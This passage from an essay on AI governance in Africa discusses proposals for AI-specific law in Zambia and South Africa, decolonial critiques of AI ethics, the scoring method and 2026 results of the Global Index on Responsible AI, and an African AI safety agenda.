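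Shilongo found a precedent for community control in Namibia's conservancies. Under a 1996 law, a conservancy committee makes sure that members benefit from local natural resources and know their rights. A similar committee for data could deal with technology companies on a community's behalf. The district that lost its loans would then have someone to negotiate for it, though the lender could ignore the committee unless it had some legal power.

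### Does AI need its own law?

The strongest argument for AI-specific law comes from cases where a clerk handles the trader's application, or where the lender stops serving her district. If no statute gives her a remedy, officials cannot create one by studying other sectors. A new law could cover systems that influence a decision as well as those that make it, and could recognise harm to groups.

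Zambia's government seems to have reached a similar view. In April 2025 the cabinet approved in principle a bill to repeal the 2021 Act and bring in a broader law that would cover AI and non-personal data, according to Zambia Monitor's *Cabinet approves repeal of data protection Act to broaden legal framework*. AI Atlas' undated *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* lists a bill to extend data protection law to AI as expected but not yet tabled, with the 2021 Act applying in the meantime.

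Plantinga and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They note that the usual restriction covers only decisions and only personal data, and they find it hard to say how much exceptionalism is justified. They mainly reply that governments should first find out how existing rules are working and invest in basic digital and data governance, which any AI law would need anyway. Governments can then consider whether and when AI needs dedicated laws and institutions.

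They can also point to rights that apply whether an official, a program or both made a decision. Under South African administrative law, a person can demand written reasons for an administrative decision that has harmed their rights. Consumer and competition law may help as well. In some countries the competition authority may be better equipped to handle privacy than the data protection authority, and South Africa's competition bodies acted for GovChat.

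Defining AI is another difficulty for a separate AI law. Plantinga and colleagues warn that a very broad definition makes regulation hard to enforce. Under a narrow one, a lender could claim that its scorecard is ordinary arithmetic, leaving the trader no better off. Extending section 62 to decisions that software makes "wholly or partly" would probably help her more, and would also protect someone rejected on the basis of a simple spreadsheet. Such a change needs new legislation but no new regulator, so it fits most of the paper's recommendations.

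The reply is less convincing about timing. Finding out how existing rules work in practice could take years, during which companies would keep using the gap, and Plantinga and colleagues do not suggest when a government should stop learning and legislate.

### Adams on ethics and decolonisation

Plantinga and colleagues see the main problem with many AI strategies as governments adopting them without asking whether they are feasible or suit local conditions. They treat the UNESCO Recommendation as a workable starting point, though they note that its instructions to states are quite specific, which can seem at odds with making policy from the bottom up. They set aside the question of what role ethics should play in AI, and refer readers to Adams's 2021 work for how that question relates to decolonisation and the politics of intelligence.

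Decolonising AI broadly means identifying and undoing the ideas and power relations from colonial rule that persist in the technology. Ethical principles need the same scrutiny. A company can test its model for fairness without asking who decided what counts as intelligence, whose data trained the model or who profits from it. If it does, its principles may make an unequal arrangement look respectable.

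Part of the inequality is economic. Teagle (2021), in *African narratives in the future of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2019 United Nations report in which American and Chinese companies accounted for 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, and African companies for 1.3%. The UN warned that countries could become "mere providers of raw data" and then have to pay for what the platforms made from it. More capable officials might negotiate better terms, but they could not change those proportions by themselves.

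Adams did not reject the Recommendation, however. She co-wrote UNESCO's regional study in 2022. Plantinga and his colleagues cite her work from that year on the primacy of the rule of law to explain why the Recommendation suits their research. Both she and Plantinga look to human rights law. Adams has pointed to African jurisprudence, and Plantinga and his co-authors want AI policy to rest on constitutions and existing rights commitments.

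Plantinga and Adams would probably differ more over a lender that obeyed every rule. If the lender gave a Lusaka market trader a clear explanation and a prompt hearing with a clerk who could overrule the software, it would meet most of the concerns in the 2024 paper. Someone starting from Adams's questions about decolonisation would still want to know who had decided what makes the trader creditworthy, and whether people like her had any part in that decision.

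## 2024 to 2026: The Global Index on Responsible AI and an African safety agenda

Adams has pursued such questions on a much larger scale through the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores governments rather than lenders or technology companies. She set out the plan in *Designing a Rights-based Global Index on Responsible AI* (2022), where she proposed turning human rights into standards for AI and discussed the limitations of human rights. The index's first edition came out in 2024 and its second in July 2026.

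### How a country gets its score

The Global Center on AI Governance recruits a researcher for each country, who answers a survey using public documents such as laws, strategies and consultation records. Regional coordinators, global reviewers and a central team then check the answers. Researchers read sources in the national languages, but the survey and its guidance are in English. Governments have no say in whether the Center includes their countries.

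The 2026 edition covers 135 countries and evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) report that the network assessed 828 government initiatives and 376 "frameworks", their term for laws, policies, strategies and guidelines.

Of the index's 38 indicators, 17 cover AI policy, five cover civil society, and 15 use existing datasets from bodies like the World Bank to cover "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law. The last one records government uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring or biometric surveillance.

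A country can earn up to 22 points on each policy indicator, up to 16 for frameworks and up to 6 for initiatives, which earn two points each. A framework's score depends mostly on the type of document. The strongest types earn 12 points, a guideline earns 7 and a draft earns 1. Broad scope, public consultation, provisions for implementation and full coverage of the topic add up to one point each. An exemption for defence and security lowers the score by 10%. If a country has two frameworks on a topic, the team averages their scores, so adding a weak guideline to a strong law can lower the country's score.

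The team converts every indicator to a scale of 0 to 100. It then averages the results within five equally weighted dimensions, which cover inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, safety, and the government's own use of AI. AI policy, civil society and enabling conditions are the three "pillars", and the final score is:

**(0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × misuse factor**

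The misuse factor is 1.00 for a country with no documented case, 0.96 for one case, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more.

Nigeria came 38th with 45.93, the best result in Africa. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, list 35 countries with documented misuse, and Nigeria is not among them, so its factor is 1.00. Many combinations of pillar scores would produce its total. To take invented figures, a country with 50 for enabling conditions and 30 for civil society would need 46.55 for AI policy:

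0.6 × 46.55 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 = 27.93 + 3 + 15 = 45.93

The penalty for misuse is small. One documented case of misuse would have cut Nigeria's score by 1.84 points, to 44.09. A government with nothing on AI and gender equality could gain slightly more than that by issuing one broad guideline and running one related project. The guideline would earn 9 points and the project 2, together half of the 22 available. Gender equality is one of three policy indicators in one of five dimensions, so the final score would rise by 50 × 1/3 × 0.6 × 1/5, or 2 points. Even with four documented cases, Nigeria would have scored 41.34 and stayed just ahead of Egypt, which came second in Africa with 41.26. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a country engaged in serious violations can still score relatively well.

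The penalty also depends on someone discovering the cases. In Africa, researchers documented cases only in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. A government that hides its systems from a weak press may escape the penalty, and the team accepts that more open countries may be penalised because they are open.

### Results for Africa and the world

The 2024 edition covered 138 countries, 41 of them African. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) reported that about two-thirds of the countries scored 25 or less out of 100. About 39% had a national AI strategy, but most strategies were unenforceable, and only 35 countries had a framework on redress for people harmed by AI. Countries did best on international cooperation, largely because they had adopted the UNESCO Recommendation. Africa needed the most support, although Adams and colleagues thought it natural for governments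 to give AI a low priority where few people used it.

In 2026 the global average score on the index was about 35, with averages of 55 in the global North and 27 in the global South. Norway came first with 74.66. Africa had the lowest regional average, 22, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Only six of the 39 African countries in the index scored above the global average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco.

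Researchers found 170 cases in which an African country had a framework on one of the policy topics, but only 21% of these were legally binding. The share with evidence of implementation ranged from about 20% for ethics and sustainability to 66% for labour and skills. Skills policies are probably easier to carry out, since a government can do so by running a course. Worldwide, 70 countries had used training courses or workshops to implement a framework, while only 28 had an independent oversight body.

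None of this shows whether Africa's overall performance improved after 2024. Adeleke and colleagues do not compare overall scores between editions, because a change may come from the new method. Rankings have the same problem. The main changes were:

- The team now counts the work of civil society organisations but not that of universities or companies.
- Researchers can record up to three initiatives for each framework, where previously they recorded one government action per topic.
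- Drafts under active discussion now count as frameworks, though for very few points.
- The final score includes a penalty for government misuse of AI.
- Enabling conditions have their own pillar. In 2024 the team used similar data to adjust the scores for laws and government actions.

The last of these changes affects countries with weak institutions. In 2024, poor scores for corruption or government effectiveness reduced a country's credit for its AI strategy. In 2026, the country gets full credit for the strategy and loses points elsewhere, so its government can offset weak institutions by publishing more documents. The team wanted to make scores easier to interpret, which is a reasonable aim, but the change gives governments more credit for policies they cannot carry out.

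The team compares matching evidence for the 130 countries in both editions. Governments in the global South had frameworks on an average of 4.7 topics in 2026, up from 2.5. But they accounted for only nine of the 76 new cases of enforceable protection, and the EU's AI Act accounted for 51.

### Overlap with the joint work

Adams and colleagues thank Plantinga as one of five reviewers of the research for the 2024 edition, but do not say what he contributed. They also thank Kristophina Shilongo and Oarabile Mudongo, who worked with him on the 2024 paper about existing law. The 2026 acknowledgements do not mention him.

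The index covers much of what concerned Plantinga and Adams in their joint work:

| Concern | Related measures in the index | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Redress, human oversight, impact assessments, government misuse | 35 countries with documented misuse |
| Inclusion | Gender, children, language, affordable devices, civil society's role in policy | 36 countries with working mechanisms for civil society to take part |
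| State capacity | Officials' skills, procurement, disclosure of government systems | 26% of countries with a framework on procurement, 18% on disclosure |

Some of these measures, especially impact assessments and redress, resemble the recommendations in the GovChat chapter. This does not show that the joint work influenced the index, because the team derived the indicators from the UNESCO Recommendation and related texts, which contain the same ideas.

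The index has no indicator devoted to collective rights of the kind in the African Charter. The 2024 report said the index would add a thematic area on people with disabilities, but in 2026 their rights count only towards the civil society scores. The second edition also no longer scores competition authorities, although competition law protected GovChat for a time.

### How much existing law counts

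In 2024 Plantinga and colleagues advised governments to examine their existing laws before writing new ones for AI. A government that did so would get some credit in the index, but probably less than one that published several AI policies.

A law can count as policy in the Global Index without "AI" in its title, but it must address the implications of AI. For EU countries, the team accepted the General Data Protection Regulation as well as the AI Act. Adams and colleagues also cite Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law, which lets people contest solely automated decisions. Zambia's 2021 Act has similar provisions and looks eligible on the same basis. A general right to written reasons for an administrative decision, however, would probably not count.

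General law also counts towards enabling conditions, where each indicator carries little weight. Data protection can add at most 1.2 points to a country's final score, and consumer protection can add another 1.2.

This may partly explain why South Africa came only 77th, one place above Libya. When the team recalculated the ranking with different weights and scaling methods, South Africa's position ranged from 48th to 79th, while Nigeria's ranged only from 36th to 46th. South Africa's institutions and civil society are probably stronger than its AI policy, so the country ranks higher when AI policy counts for less.

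Adeleke and colleagues call the statistical check that produced these ranges independent. The main report credits a statistical review to Daniela Benavente, who also co-authored the methodology, so an audit by someone outside the project would still be useful.

### Paper, practice and a global yardstick

A ranking like this can reward written policy over implementation. On a policy indicator, a binding law with full marks in every category but no initiatives earns 16 of the 22 points, while a non-binding guideline with three training projects can earn 15. Plantinga and Adams had concluded in 2021 that broad participation achieves little without the Treasury's influence over budgets, but a policy's budget provisions earn at most a quarter of a point in the index.

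Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly assess whether measures are effective or how AI affects people's rights in practice. They advise readers to look at the underlying evidence, which they publish. For the main report, Adams and colleagues mostly chose simple counts, such as the number of countries with a framework on children's rights, because readers can understand and act on counts more easily than scores. These steps help researchers who open the dataset but do less to restrain ministers who want a better rank, since the quickest way to get one may be to publish guidelines and hold workshops.

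The index also sets a global standard of its own, even though a South African organisation runs it. The team used the EU AI Act as a reference for deciding what counts as misuse. It also credited 21 EU members with binding rules on up to ten indicators because of EU law. African countries lack this advantage because the African Union has no binding AI law. The team's core members set the weights for the first edition by dividing 100 points among the pillars, and the 2026 weights follow the same reasoning.

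In the index's defence, African governments adopted the UNESCO Recommendation, on which the team based its indicators, and people with local knowledge gather the evidence. IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* describes the index as the most important data collection of its kind led from the global South, though IDRC funds the index. In *Why is global measurement important?*, the Center argues that reliable information "gains the trust of a community with shared interests and values". This defence is weaker, because critics of global frameworks doubt that the values are shared.

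Two forewords to the 2026 report discuss what a low score means. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme attributes poor implementation to shortages of money, infrastructure, technical skill and bargaining power, and warns against reading it simply as a lack of ambition. Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation argues that countries in the South have to regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot yet replace, and he rejects the idea that they just need help to catch up. His argument is close to the concern about dependence in the joint work. It is a sensible way to read the results, but journalists who report only a country's rank will leave it out.

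### An African agenda for AI safety

Adams and colleagues also found that governments mostly treat AI safety as a technical problem. Only 49 of the 135 countries have a framework on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. In their 2025 paper, Segun and 24 co-authors, including Adams and Plantinga, take a much broader view of safety.

According to the Global Center on AI Governance, the paper covers disinformation, surveillance, bias, cybercrime, lost or disrupted work, environmental damage and threats to critical sectors. Its main argument is that social, economic and political conditions in Africa may worsen these harms. For example, a faked recording of a candidate is harder to discredit in a language that few fact-checkers speak. The paper identifies large gaps in safety infrastructure and in governments' capacity to manage AI. It ends with a five-pillar plan to strengthen safety,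 protect vulnerable communities and give Africans more influence over global AI governance.

Surveillance and bias were already concerns in the GovChat chapter. The safety paper adds harms that no municipality could prevent by assessing its own software. Fraudsters who clone voices operate outside public procurement, and a data centre may strain the water supply of people who never use its services. Preventing these harms takes police, electoral bodies and environmental regulators as well as data protection authorities. The paper's agenda therefore requires more of the state than the earlier work did, although that work had already found the state short of skilled staff.

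Some of this work has begun at the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which Adams and Jonathan Shock lead and which the Center runs with the University of Cape Town. In one of its projects, researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" to develop categories and registers of the harms that AI causes to women and girls. The people affected help to define what counts as harm, whereas the index team fixes its categories before it looks for evidence. The project's approach therefore suits Adams's questions about who decides better than the index does, though its results will be harder to compare between countries.

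Adams has recently described AI inequality mainly as a problem of power. In the Center's 2025/26 annual report, she writes that the future of AI cannot be left to "those with the greatest technological power", far from the people most affected. She points to weak public infrastructure, exclusion from global markets and unequal access to rights and remedies. When the Center released the second edition of the index, she described a gap between "responsible AI as a commitment and responsible AI as a capability", and called on governments to establish enforceable obligations, independent oversight, public disclosure, monitoring and redress. The index does not assess the conduct of large technology companies, which hold much of the power she describes.
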